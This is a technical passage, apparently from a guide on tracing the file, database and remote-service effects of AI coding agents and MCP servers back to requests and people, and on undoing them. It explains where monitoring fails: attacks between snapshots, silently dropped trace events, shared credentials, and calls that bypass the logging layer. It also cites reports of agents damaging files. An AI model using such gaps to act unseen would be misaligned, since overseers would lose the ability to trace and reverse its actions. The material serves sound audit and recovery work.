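Comparing two file listings shows only what differs between them. If the server creates a temporary file, sends it somewhere and deletes it between the two listings, they are identical. Houssel and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by acting between snapshots, and that snapshots omit processes and network activity. The comparison also misses any write after the second listing, unless the analyst makes another one afterwards.

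The lists don't show who made a change. If the developer saves a file in an editor during the call, that file appears alongside the server's changes. If requests 41 and 42 run at the same time, one comparison covers both. Hashing a large project can also take longer than the call. Filesystems that support snapshots can save the earlier state much faster, and the snapshot may help restore files later.

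The two methods work well together because a comparison finds changed files and a trace identifies the process that wrote them. If `diff` lists a file and the trace contains no write to it, either the trace lost an event or a process outside the trace's filter made the change. This check takes little work to run after every important call.

### A test with planted effects

An empty trace is evidence that the server had no effect on the machine only if the trace would have recorded one. An operator can test this by causing known effects and checking whether they appear in the trace.

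Houssel and colleagues did this for several research monitors that record system activity, using workloads with a known number of events, such as 50,000 process starts. They calculated the share of lost events as:

loss = (1 − events recorded ÷ events expected) × 100%

The four monitors that built a graph of the activity lost 90% to 100% of events in most workloads. A fifth, eAudit, wrote out the raw events and lost none. These workloads were much heavier than a typical agent session, but a large build can also start thousands of processes. In the MCPSpy code reproduced by Linux Code Review Hub, the probe discards events without counting them when the buffer for outgoing events is full, so losses can happen silently.

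Two projects have tested MCP servers with planted input. In one of them, *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) put unique values into files, environment variables and tool arguments, then searched the servers' output for them. In one round they ran 33 real servers and found planted values in the output of 12. They warn that a server whose output contains no planted value may still have passed the data on in encoded form. Unique values are also useful in a trace, because they identify the source of an effect without relying on its timing.

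In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) ran servers one at a time in a container, sent them generated calls and recorded the results with eBPF. The method flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers, but five of them received the same risk score, 60.7, even though one had hidden instructions and another had outdated packages. The test included no harmless server, so the score may partly reflect what any JavaScript server does when it runs. A planted-effect test therefore needs controls, meaning effects that no request caused.

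For the invented session, the developer could write a small test tool and add it to the database server. Each call receives a unique value and does four things:

1. It creates a marker file with the value in its name.
2. It starts a child process with the value among its arguments.
3. It opens a connection to a local test program, on a port reserved for that call.
4. Five seconds after replying, it writes a second file.

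The developer makes 50 calls in 25 overlapping pairs and leaves ten seconds between pairs. Within each pair, both requests arrive before either starts work, and both finish the first three steps before either gets a reply. The server uses Anand's map, with one entry per process. For this test, the probes also log events from 4150 that have no map entry, so that the developer can distinguish missing events from unattributed ones. The invented results are:

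| Effect | Planted | Found | Charged to the right request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker file | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Child process | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Connection | 50 | 48 | 24 |
| Delayed write | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 198 | 74 |

The trace found 198 of 200 effects (99%) but attributed only 74 of those 198 (37%) to the right request. Counting only the effects it found would make the record look nearly perfect. The trace attributed half of the immediate effects to the wrong request because the second request in each pair overwrote the first. It linked the delayed writes to no request because the server had already deleted the request's entry.

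Repeating the test with a wrapper that sends one request at a time would attribute 148 effects correctly, or 75%, if the trace again lost two connections. The 50 delayed writes would still be unattributed. Running each call in its own process would attribute those too, as long as the process and its map entry last until the write.

As a control, the server could also write 20 files on a timer while calls are in progress. No request causes these writes, but a map with one entry per process would attribute all 20 to whichever request was current. The developer should count these false links separately, because otherwise a monitor that attributed every event on the machine to some request could score well.

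The number of trials limits what a perfect result can show. If a monitor misses none of n independent planted effects, the highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 30 successes out of 30, as in each of Agent-Warden's tests, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 planted effects of the same kind without a miss. The bound holds only for the conditions tested, so the test should use the same transport, filters and load as real work. The test is worth repeating after a kernel upgrade, because the internal functions that many probes attach to can change between versions.

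## Tracing a change in a remote service to a request and a person

At 14:05 the agent in the invented session asked the issue tracker's MCP server to open an issue about the new column. The author of the resulting issue, number 318, is `eng-bot`, an account that the agents of twelve developers share. The vendor's machines created the issue, so the best evidence is the vendor's audit log, the service's own record of who changed what. Whether someone can use that log to trace the issue to one developer's agent depends mostly on the credential the agent used.

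### Credential, person, session and request

"Who opened issue 318?" is really four questions.

| Question | Answer for issue 318 | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential? | The token in `TRACKER_TOKEN`, which belongs to `eng-bot` | The service's audit log |
| Which person? | Dana | Sign-in records, or the agent's log |
| Which agent session? | `s-81f2` | The agent's log, or a session field in the service's log |
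| Which request? | One `tools/call` message at 14:05:20 | The agent's log, joined to the service's log |

A credential is whatever a program presents to prove that it may act, such as a token, a key or a password. The service has to check the credential on every request, so it can reliably log the first answer. It doesn't need the other three to do its job, and it receives them only if another program passes them on.

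With a shared credential, an investigator can answer only the first question. Every issue that `eng-bot` opens has the same author, whichever of the twelve developers' agents asked for it. Someone who copied the token could also have opened any of these issues.

If Dana's agent used Dana's own token, the log would name the right person but might not distinguish the agent's work from that of Dana's scripts, or one agent session from another. A separate token for each agent session answers the first three questions, provided the company records whom it issued each token to. This works even if the service's log has no field for agents, but the service must let the company create and revoke tokens automatically.

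### GitHub's audit log

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the fields `actor_is_agent`, `agent_session_id` and `user`, which identifies the person who initiated the event. An enterprise owner can find agent events from the last 180 days with the filter `actor:Copilot`. A reader can therefore answer three of the four questions from the entry for a new pull request, if that entry also includes the token.

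Judging by its name, the filter probably covers only Copilot sessions, which GitHub can identify because it runs or manages them. If Claude Code on Dana's laptop opens a pull request with Dana's personal token, GitHub receives an ordinary request, and the log entry probably names Dana without showing that an agent was involved.

According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, audit log entries can include the type of authentication, the token's scopes and a SHA-256 hash of the token. An analyst who has the token can compute the same hash and search the log for actions taken with it. If Dana gave the agent its own token, this search separates the agent's actions from Dana's.

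GitHub's audit log excludes client session data, such as the prompts a user sends to Copilot locally, according to *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* by the security company Cantina. GitHub has begun to offer that data separately. Its *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a stream of session data to a company's own log collector and an interface for fetching the last 48 hours. Each streamed record holds the body of a request or response, cut off if the record would exceed 1 MB. These records have a `github_request_id`, and GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists a `request_id` among the fields of audit events. Despite their similar names, these fields shouldn't be used to join the records, because the first belongs to a call to Copilot and the second to the operation that GitHub logged.

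Webhooks are a better source than the audit log for everyday work such as issues and commits. A webhook is a message that GitHub sends to a company's server when a chosen event happens. Panther describes audit logs as evidence of changes to settings, and webhooks as the source for commits, pull requests and workflow runs. A team that wants its own record of new issues should subscribe to webhooks beforehand and save the messages.

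### AWS CloudTrail

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs several MCP servers for its cloud. The main one, AWS MCP Server, became generally available in May 2026 (InfoQ, *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance*, 2026). The server records tool calls in CloudTrail, the log of activity in an AWS account.

AWS's sample log entry for a tool call contains the caller's identity and IP address, an exact copy of the request's parameters, the reply and a session ID. The last part of that session ID is Base64 that decodes to an account name, `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:developer`. AWS also warns that a tool's name in CloudTrail can differ from the name the client lists. For example, `aws___retrieve_skill` appears in CloudTrail as `retrieve_skill`, so a search for the full name finds nothing.

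This entry is a request record. The effect is in a second entry, which comes from the AWS service that made the change. AWS's *Logging Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio MCP calls using Amazon CloudTrail* prints such a pair for a tool that helps upgrade data-processing jobs:

| Field | Tool call | Action during the call |
|---|---|---|
| Event name | `CallPrivilegedTool` | `AddJobFlowSteps` |
| Arguments | Masked with asterisks | The cluster's ID and the steps added |
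| `invokedBy` | Not shown | The MCP server's service name |
| `requestID` | Ends in `9012` | Ends in `9013` |
| `sharedEventID` | None | Ends in `9012` |

Here the first entry hides the arguments, and only the second identifies the cluster that changed. The `invokedBy` field shows that the action came through the MCP server. The action's `sharedEventID` equals the tool call's `requestID`, which would be an ideal way to join the two entries. But AWS doesn't explain the match, and the IDs are obviously placeholders, so an operator should make two test calls and check whether real entries match the same way.

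AWS also labels the request itself. According to AWS, when one of its managed MCP servers forwards a request, the server sets `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to true and puts its own name in `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`. Administrators can use these keys in access rules, for example to let agents read stored files but not delete them. The keys show that a request came through a managed MCP server, although AWS presents them as a way to tell AI-driven actions from human ones. An agent that runs the `aws` command in its shell doesn't go through the MCP server, so its requests lack the label.

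Whether CloudTrail has an entry for a change depends on its settings. CloudTrail distinguishes management events, such as creating a storage bucket, from data events, which are operations on or inside a resource. It logs management events by default, but customers have to turn on data events in a trail, a setting that delivers log files to storage. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, the free event history covers 90 days and shows only management events.

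AWS's sample entry for AWS MCP Server has the category "Data", but the consultancy Classmethod got "Management" when it tried the preview (*AWS MCP Server has been announced for use in Preview at #AWSreInvent*). A harmless test call can confirm that calls appear in the event history before anyone relies on it.

AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes between a call and its delivery to the log, but this time is not guaranteed. Customers can validate the log files to detect changes made after delivery.

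### PostgreSQL and the comparison

PostgreSQL's log depends even more on its settings. By default it doesn't record successful statements. With `log_statement = 'ddl'`, it logs statements that change the database's structure, including the migration's `ALTER TABLE`. PostgreSQL writes this line before it runs the statement, so a migration that fails and rolls back leaves the same line as one that succeeds. To tell which happened, the analyst needs to check the log for a later error or look at the table.

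By default, each log line starts with a time and a process number but no account. With `%u` and `%a` in the `log_line_prefix` setting, each line also shows the database account and the application name. The client chooses the application name, so process 4150 could set it to `s-81f2` to put the agent session in every line, but anyone else with the password could use the same name.

| | GitHub's audit log | AWS CloudTrail | PostgreSQL's log |
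|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The user who initiated the event | An AWS user, role or service | The database account, if configured |
| Mark for agents or MCP servers | Agent flag and session ID for Copilot | MCP server's name; session ID in some entries | None, unless the client sets an application name |
| Left out | Local prompts | The conversation; data events unless turned on; some servers' arguments | Successful statements unless turned on |
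| Delay | No figure given for agent events | About five minutes on average | Almost none |
| Retention | 180 days | 90 days in the event history; longer in a trail | Set by the operator |

None of the three logs can identify Dana if the request arrives with a shared credential. GitHub comes closest for its own agent, because it can identify who started the session.

### MCP servers that don't distinguish their callers

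Many MCP servers don't pass the caller's identity to the service behind them, so the service receives only the server's identity. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* calls this caller identity confusion. A server obtains permission once, for example when a user enters a Slack token, and then uses that permission for every later call, whoever sends it.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* measured how common this is in 6,137 server projects, 2,421 written in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. The researchers built MCPAuthChecker, a program that finds where each tool's code begins and follows every path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. On each path, it looks for a check that the current caller is allowed to perform the operation. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server,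 calls the tool and tests whether the call succeeds.

The researchers classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Their breakdown adds up to 1,279 servers with tools that check nothing, 242 with tools that check once and remember the result, and 1,639 with tools that check at run time but inconsistently. These counts total more than 2,846 because a server can have tools of several kinds. The breakdown covers only about 5,400 of the servers, and 53% of those are insecure. Popular servers were no more secure, as only 23 of the 66 classified servers with over 1,000 GitHub stars were secure.

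The headline figure may be too high. The program recognised authorisation with a recall of 92.3% for Python and 90.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript. If that means it missed one check in ten or so, it will have counted some servers as insecure even though they check authorisation. A stdio server that only one agent process can reach may also be safe without any check, since the study's attacks depend on someone else reaching the server over a network.

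The finding is more serious for attribution than for security, because even harmless callers go unidentified. One of the study's examples is a Slack server that authenticates once with a powerful token and uses it for every call. If two developers' agents post through that server, Slack records the same account for both. Only the server could have told them apart, and only if it logged who was calling.

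### Delegated tokens

MCP's authorisation rules forbid the server to repair this by passing Dana's token on to the service behind it. A server must also accept only tokens issued for itself. Without these rules, a token meant for one service would work at another, and the request would appear in the second service's log as coming from Dana's client, with no sign of the server in between.

The server therefore needs another credential. A single service token is the easiest to set up, but a delegated token is better because it names both the person and the program acting for them. OAuth is the usual way for a user to let a program act for them without giving it a password. RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging one OAuth token for another, defines how to get a delegated token.

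Suppose the vendor's MCP server creates issues through a separate tracker API. The exchange would work like this:

1. Dana signs in, and the agent receives a token that is valid only at the MCP server.
2. The agent sends its `tools/call` with that token.
3. The MCP server sends the token to an authorisation server as the `subject_token`, together with its own token as the `actor_token`.
4. The authorisation server checks both and issues a short-lived token for the tracker API.
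5. The MCP server creates the issue with the new token, and the API can log its contents.

If the first token already named the agent, the contents of the new one could be:

```json
{"iss":"https://login.tracker.example",
 "aud":"https://api.tracker.example",
 "sub":"dana","scope":"issues:write","exp":1789395000,
 "act":{"sub":"tracker-mcp",
        "act":{"sub":"example-agent"}}}
```

The `sub` claim names the person the request is made for, the outer `act` claim names the program currently acting, and the inner `act` names the program that acted before it. Under the standard, the current program is the only actor a service may consider when deciding on access. Earlier actors are listed for information.

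RFC 8693 also allows a token with Dana as `sub` and no `act` claim, which it calls impersonation. The API would then log the issue as Dana's own work. Even with `act`, the token identifies programs rather than conversations, so another field is needed to identify the agent session and the request. The standard doesn't require anyone to log any of this.

Vendors have started to build this chain into gateways. Security Boulevard's *Connect AWS Bedrock AgentCore to an OAuth-Protected MCP Server* (2026), a vendor's tutorial, shows how to connect an AWS agent service to an MCP gateway with token exchange, and shows the resulting chain in the gateway's audit log. The agent service uses OAuth's client credentials flow, in which a program signs in as itself. Unless the service also supplies a user's token, the chain starts with a program and the log doesn't identify a person.

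According to AWS, each AWS MCP Server access token belongs to one client, one MCP server and one user's sign-in session, and contains encrypted AWS credentials that the client can't read. Requests made with the token have the sign-in session's identifier in their context, and CloudTrail also records when AWS issued the token. An analyst can therefore trace a changed resource to the sign-in, and then to the person. But AWS can renew the one-hour access tokens for up to 12 hours, so a single sign-in may cover a whole day of unrelated agent sessions. Automated agents can also get a token without an interactive sign-in, and an analyst can then trace the change only to the AWS credentials the agent already had.

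### Case identifiers in tool interfaces

A bank that refuses someone credit must still be able to explain the refusal long after the agent's session has ended. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) begins with a system of agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. Its MCP tools fetched credit records, verified documents and looked up policies. Each tool call left a log entry, but none contained the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a refused application couldn't find the calls that had led to the refusal.

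The team required the case number as a header on every tool call and logged it with every response. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the full chain of calls from the case number alone. However, developers had to change every existing tool to accept the number and pass it on, then retest and revalidate each one. Guda and colleagues conclude that a company should design this kind of identifier into its tools from the start, because a logging system added later can't supply it.

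The access system at the same team's company was designed for human employees with job descriptions, so the agents got service accounts that could do far more than any one task required. Access reviews flagged the excess permissions, although nobody had abused them.

The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a program can determine from the case number alone whether the record is complete. Each event in a case gets the next sequence number, so a missing entry leaves a gap. The most important condition is that every tool runs through the layer that writes the log. If a script calls a service directly, the call gets no sequence number and leaves no gap, so the program may report an incomplete record as complete. Guda and colleagues call this the dominant practical failure. The audit records are confidential, so outsiders can't verify how well the remedy worked, but the original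 fault is plausible because MCP has no required field for a case.

For issue 318, the equivalent of a case number would be the session `s-81f2`. The agent process should attach it to each call, because a language model may leave it out or copy it incorrectly. If the agent opens three issues in one session, the session ID doesn't distinguish them, but the span ID from the trace context identifies each call. If the vendor's API has no field for either ID, the agent process can add a line such as "Agent request 3f9a61c07be2d854" to the text of the issue. That reference remains even if the vendor keeps no log, although anyone who can edit the issue can remove it.

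### Matching by identifier or by time

The reply to the agent's request may contain the issue number, 318. The analyst can then go straight from the request record to the issue, and needs the vendor's log only to confirm the reply. Matching by a shared identifier gives a definite answer if the identifier is unique and nobody has forged it.

Suppose instead that the reply was just "Issue created." The agent sent the request at 14:05:20.1 and received the reply at 14:05:20.6. The analyst has to look for an issue that `eng-bot` opened in that half-second, and another agent may have opened one then too.

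The risk is easy to estimate if other issues arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate r. In a window of length w, the expected number of them is rw. The number that actually arrives follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of none is e^(−rw). The chance of at least one false candidate is therefore:

1 − e^(−rw)

Say `eng-bot` opens about two other issues a minute, because it also reports failing tests. That is r = 1/30 per second.

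| Window | rw | Chance of at least one false candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 10 seconds | 0.33 | 28% |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 86% |

The half-second window is realistic only if the two clocks agree. If the vendor's clock may differ from the laptop's by up to d in either direction, the window grows by 2d. An uncertainty of 4.75 seconds therefore widens the window from half a second to ten seconds. If the tracker shows only the minute in which an issue was opened, the analyst should expect false candidates. A delay before an entry reaches the log doesn't widen the window, as long as the entry includes the time of the event itself.

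Comparing other details makes r smaller. If one in twenty of the other issues belongs to the project `shop`, considering only that project brings the risk for ten seconds back down to 1.7%. Comparing the issue's title and text can reduce the risk much further, but it doesn't help with a retry, because the agent may have sent the same text twice.

These percentages are the chance that a false candidate exists, which is different from the chance that a match is wrong. If the connection broke before any reply arrived, the analyst doesn't know whether the request created an issue at all. Let p be the probability that it did, judged before looking at the log, and suppose the window contains exactly one candidate. Either the request created it and no other issue arrived, or the request failed and one other issue arrived. The probability that the candidate is the right one is then:

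p / (p + (1 − p)rw)

With p = 0.5, this gives 98% for the half-second window and 75% for the ten-second one, so a single candidate is weaker evidence when the window is wide.

The chance of at least one false candidate also grows with the number of requests. If an analyst matches 200 requests by time, with a half-second window for each, about three will have a false candidate, and the chance that none does is only 3.6%. The formula's assumption is also optimistic, because agents often act in bursts, for instance when a merged change triggers several at once. Similar events then cluster around the moments the analyst is examining.

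### When the service keeps no usable log

Some vendors offer customers no audit log, or include one only in an expensive plan. The vendor may still have internal records, so the developer should ask for them before they are routinely deleted. Notification emails and saved webhook messages are also worth collecting because they can show the issue's original contents.

Without any of these, the analyst can still compare the request record with the issue as it is now. If the project, title and text match, and nobody else is likely to have written that text, it is reasonable to conclude that the agent's request created issue 318. The request record supplies Dana and the session. A careful report would separate what the records show from what the analyst infers:

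> At 14:05:20, the agent in Dana's session s-81f2 sent the tracker a request to create an issue and received a success reply. Issue 318 has the requested text, and its author is the shared account eng-bot. We infer that this request created it. The vendor supplied no log, so we can't confirm this or rule out other changes.

The last sentence matters most to anyone who wants to undo the session's work, because the MCP server could have edited a second issue while handling the same call.

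## Undoing changes on the local machine

At 15:00 Dana decides to undo the session's changes. The 14 source files and the table `orders` are on the laptop, so Dana doesn't need a vendor's help to restore them. The agent's own undo command can't remove the column and may not restore every file.

### What agent checkpoints save

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every prompt, and the `/rewind` command returns files to their state at a checkpoint. According to Anthropic, checkpoints track only changes made with Claude Code's editing tools. They don't track changes made by shell commands, and they usually miss those made by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). They also skip symbolic and hard links. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one.

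Anthropic's checkpoint documentation doesn't mention MCP servers. Since an MCP server doesn't write through Claude Code's editing tools, `/rewind` probably misses its changes too. It would restore the 14 files if Claude Code had edited them, but probably not if Serena's rename tool had changed them.

A rewind can also remove too much. Anthropic says that Claude Code restores the whole file, so if an editing tool has changed a file, rewinding also undoes any changes made to it by a command such as `sed -i`. Dana's own later edits to that file would presumably be lost too.

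Other agents save the whole project in a shadow Git repository, separate from the project's own. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes how the coding agent commits the project's files there after every tool use, including shell commands. Gemini CLI does this before running a tool that modifies files, but only if the user has turned the feature on, according to Google's *Checkpointing*.

| Agent | When it saves | What it restores | Changes by shell commands | Changes by MCP servers |
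|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each prompt | Files its editing tools changed | Only in those files | Not documented; probably the same |
| Cline | After each tool use | All project files | Yes | Not documented; probably yes, within the project |
| Gemini CLI | Before file-modifying tools | All project files | Yes, if made after the snapshot | Not documented; probably the same |

A shadow repository captures the contents of files regardless of which program wrote them, so it should include an MCP server's changes, but restoring it can also discard Dana's. Cline warns that a shadow repository may use a lot of storage and slow the agent down in very large projects.

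OpenDev, a terminal agent, uses both a log of tool edits and snapshots of the project. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explains that the log can undo the last operation but misses side effects such as `npm install` changing `package-lock.json`. OpenDev therefore also saves a snapshot in a shadow repository at each step, and its undo command restores the files that differ from that snapshot.

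Documentation leaves gaps, so it's worth testing an agent's undo before relying on it. One way is to have an editing tool, a shell command and an MCP server each change a different file in a scratch project, change a fourth by hand, and then restore.

None of these checkpoints would remove the column from `orders`, because PostgreSQL keeps its data outside the project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) covers 207 public reports of agents harming files or of attacks that could make them do so. About 42% involved files outside the project. Where the report showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so the unrecoverable share in everyday use is probably lower.

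### Filesystem snapshots

A copy-on-write filesystem, such as ZFS or Btrfs, normally writes changed data to a free block and leaves the old block alone. A snapshot keeps the list of old blocks, so taking one requires almost no copying. Every program's writes go through the filesystem, so the snapshot preserves the old data whether the agent or a build script changed it. The old blocks take up space until someone deletes the snapshot.

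However, rolling back to a snapshot undoes everyone's changes, not only the agent's. If Dana took a snapshot at 13:39 and rolls back at 15:00, the rollback also removes whatever Dana, colleagues and other agents saved on that filesystem in between. Zhong and colleagues note that a ZFS rollback discards the changes made after the snapshot, including evidence of what went wrong. Dana should copy the current state elsewhere before rolling back.

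The snapshot also misses data on other volumes. If PostgreSQL's data directory is on a second disk, rolling back the first disk leaves the column in place. Similarly, developers usually mount the project into a container from the host, in which case a snapshot of the container's own filesystem omits the project.

OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, leaves the original files untouched and puts changes in a separate writable layer. Discarding that layer undoes them all. But the layer captures only changes made by programs that access the files through the overlay, and a service that started at boot normally doesn't. A single layer also can't separate one command's changes from those of the next. When Zhong and colleagues stacked a new layer for each snapshot, OverlayFS failed at about 50 layers.

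The paper's own filesystem, YoloFS, instead records changes in a journal and holds them back until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state. In 11 tests with commands that secretly did damage, Claude Code noticed and reversed it in 8. In the other three, it took the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS covers commands that run inside its mount. The paper describes a hook that runs the agent's commands there but no equivalent for MCP servers, so process 4150 would probably bypass YoloFS.

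A virtual machine snapshot can cover the whole disk and, in some products, memory. If the whole agent runs inside the machine, as Anthropic describes for Claude Code, the snapshot also includes the MCP servers that the agent starts.

*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compares a full machine snapshot with a saved Git diff on a task designed to show the difference. An agent had made progress in a SQLite database outside the project's Git repository, and a new agent had to finish the work. The new agent succeeded in four of five attempts from the snapshot and in none of five from the diff. Because the task was designed so that the diff would lack the database, the result doesn't show how often this problem matters in practice. Graviet also works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes used in the test.

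### Undoing one request and keeping later work

Dana usually wants to reverse the rename and keep everything done since. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this kind of selective undo on an agent's own internal state. In each of 300 tasks, a program had to reverse one change while preserving a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time because it removed both changes. Restoring only the values the first change had modified worked in all 300 tasks when the later change affected a different part of the state, but in only 159 when both affected the same part.

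The same approach works for files, as long as someone checks for overlaps:

1. Take the effect record for the request and list every file it created, changed, renamed or deleted.
2. For each file, find its contents just before the request, just after it, and now.
3. If the file is the same now as just after the request, restore the earlier version.
4. If it already matches the earlier version, leave it alone.
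5. If it matches neither, something else has written to it. Set it aside and settle it by hand.

Comparing hashes is safer than comparing modification times, which programs can set to any value. But a file can't be restored from its hash, so Dana also needs the old contents, which can come from version control, the inverse edits in a log of LSP messages, or a filesystem snapshot. Dana can copy one file out of a snapshot without rolling back the rest.

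For the rename, the comparison might give:

| Files | Before the rename | After the rename | At 15:00 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 source files | Version A | Version B | Version B | Restore A |
| `cli.py` | Version A | Version B | Version A | None; Dana has already reverted it |
| `jobs.py` | Version A | Version B | Version C | Merge by hand |

Dana added a line near the top of `jobs.py` at 14:20. Git can keep that line and reverse the rename below it:

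```sh
git merge-file jobs.py jobs.after.py jobs.before.py
```

This command computes the difference between the last two files, which is the rename in reverse, and applies it to the first. If Dana had rewritten the line that calls `load_config`, Git would mark a conflict instead, and Dana would have to resolve it.

If the request created a file, Dana should delete it, again only if nobody has changed it since. If the request deleted a file, Dana should check that no one has put a new file at the same path before restoring it.

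The check for later writers doesn't catch new code in other files that depends on the change. Suppose a colleague wrote `report.py` at 14:40 and it calls `load_config`. The rename never touched `report.py`, so the file isn't in the effect record, but restoring the other files breaks it. Searching the project for `load_config` and running the tests should find such cases.

### Stopping the server before restoring its files

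A long-running server can overwrite a restored file with the data it still holds in memory. Suppose the project also had a code-search server that keeps an index of function names in memory and saves it to `/shop/.index/symbols.json` every five minutes. Dana restores that file at 15:00, so it lists `load_cfg` again. At 15:05 the server saves its in-memory copy, which still lists `load_config`, and the agent starts looking for a function that no longer exists.

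The effect of restoring a file that a server has open depends partly on how the restore writes the file. If the restore overwrites the existing file, the server can write old data back into it. If the restore puts a new file in place under the same name, the server may keep using the old file, which no longer has a name, and anything it writes there is lost when it closes the file.

Restoring files is riskier for databases. PostgreSQL delays writing changed blocks to disk, so restoring its files while it runs can mix old and new blocks and corrupt the database. SQLite may keep recent changes in a second file whose name ends in `-wal`. Restoring the main file next to a newer `-wal` file can also corrupt the database, so the two files need to be saved and restored together.

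The safe order is to stop the server, restore, restart and verify:

1. **Stop.** Close the agent process first so that it doesn't restart its stdio servers. Then stop any server still running and close the affected files in editors, which may hold unsaved text. `lsof +D /shop` lists processes that have files open there, though a server can hold old data without having a file open.
2. **Restore.** Wait until the server has exited, since it may save its memory on the way out. Copy the current files somewhere safe, then restore the old ones.
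3. **Restart.** The server now reads the restored files. Delete any index or cache that it built from the newer ones, so that it has to build a fresh one.
4. **Verify.** Compare the files' hashes with the intended versions and make a read-only call to the server. Compare the hashes again after the server's next scheduled save.

A restart loses whatever the server held only in memory. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by saving the memory of an agent's processes together with the files. The system freezes the agent's container while copying both, so the copies match. To roll back, it stops the container, reverses changes in outside services with compensating actions, restores the files, and restarts the processes from their saved memory. In the paper's tests on system and database administration, this added 1% to 3% to task time. The system restores only processes inside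 the container, so PostgreSQL would count as an outside service.

The agent's conversation can also be out of date after a rollback. It still contains the message that the rename succeeded, so the model may write new code that calls `load_config`. Guo and colleagues add a note to the conversation about the files' current state, and Dana can do the same by hand. In Gemini CLI, a restore also brings back the original tool request for approval, so a user who accepts it out of habit repeats the change.

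### Reversing the migration

The easiest time to reverse the migration was before PostgreSQL committed it. PostgreSQL can run most changes to a table's structure inside a transaction, a group of statements that takes effect all together or not at all:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN archived_at timestamptz;
-- inspect the table here
ROLLBACK;
```

`ROLLBACK` removes the column, and `COMMIT` in its place would keep it. If process 4150 crashes before either runs, PostgreSQL rolls back by itself. A database tool could pause at the comment and ask Dana to approve the result, but nobody else could read or write `orders` while it waited. On a busy database it's better to try the migration on a copy. Some database products can't roll back this change. MySQL, for example, commits an `ALTER TABLE` at once.

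In the invented session, the reply "Applied 1 migration." suggests that PostgreSQL has already committed the migration. Dana can check by looking for the column from a second connection, where it is visible only after a commit.

After that, there are two usual ways to undo the migration. One is to run a down-migration, a script that reverses the structural change, here by dropping the column. The other is to restore a backup. Suppose Dana made one at 14:00, two minutes before the migration. By 15:00, customers have placed 40 new orders, and staff have archived six old ones by filling in `archived_at`.

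| Method | 40 new orders | Six archive dates |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the 14:00 backup over the table | Lost | Lost |
| Drop the column | Kept | Lost |
| Copy the dates to another table, then drop the column | Kept | Kept, in the other table |

Restoring the backup is the worst choice here, even though it returns the table exactly to its earlier state. To keep everything, Dana first has to stop the shop's software from using the column, and can then run:

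```sql
BEGIN;
LOCK TABLE orders IN ACCESS EXCLUSIVE MODE;
CREATE TABLE saved_archive_dates AS
  SELECT id, archived_at FROM orders
  WHERE archived_at IS NOT NULL;
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN archived_at;
COMMIT;
```

The lock stops anyone from archiving a seventh order between the copy and the drop. If a view (a saved query) uses the column, the drop fails. Adding `CASCADE` deletes the view along with the column, so Dana should check what depends on the column first.

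Most migration tools also keep a table of the scripts they have run. If Dana drops the column by hand and leaves the entry for `0042_add_archived_at.sql`, the tool will skip that script the next time someone tries to apply it. The tool's down command, if it has one, normally removes the entry too.

A down-migration is harder when the script also changed or deleted rows, because the script doesn't contain the old values. Dana could restore the backup into a separate database and copy the missing rows from there. Guo and colleagues instead save the old values beforehand. A program between the agent and the database adds two statements to each supported change, one that stores the affected rows as they were before the change and one that stores the rows' keys after it. The change and both added statements run in a single transaction, so the undo data exists whenever the change does. The program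 rejects requests that it can't make reversible.

Their method assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works on. In a shared table, a colleague may have corrected a row after the agent changed it, and restoring the old value would erase that correction. The method stores the row's keys after the agent's change but not the values the agent wrote, so it can't detect the later edit. If it also saved the new values, Dana could apply the same test as for files and restore a row only if it still contains what the agent wrote.

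To verify the result, Dana can run `pg_dump --schema-only`, which prints the database's structure, and compare the output with the structure in the 14:00 backup. The only difference should be the new table of saved dates. If an index is also missing, the migration did more than its name suggested, and the down-migration has to recreate the index.

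## Undoing changes in remote services

After Dana has restored the files and the table, issue 318 is still open in the tracker. Dana can use only the operations the vendor offers and the earlier versions it keeps, because Dana can't stop the vendor's server or copy old data into its database. What Dana can undo therefore depends on the service, and often on how soon somebody notices the change.

### What a service can restore

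Some services keep the earlier state for a while in a version history, trash folder or backup. If the service has nothing to restore, undoing the change requires a compensating action, which is a new operation that offsets the old one. For example, a refund offsets a payment, but both stay on the statement. Other effects are permanent. A colleague can't unread a message, and anyone who saw a password may still know it.

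Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days, according to Railway's *Backups*. The table lists these limits with some other common cases.

| Effect | Way back | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
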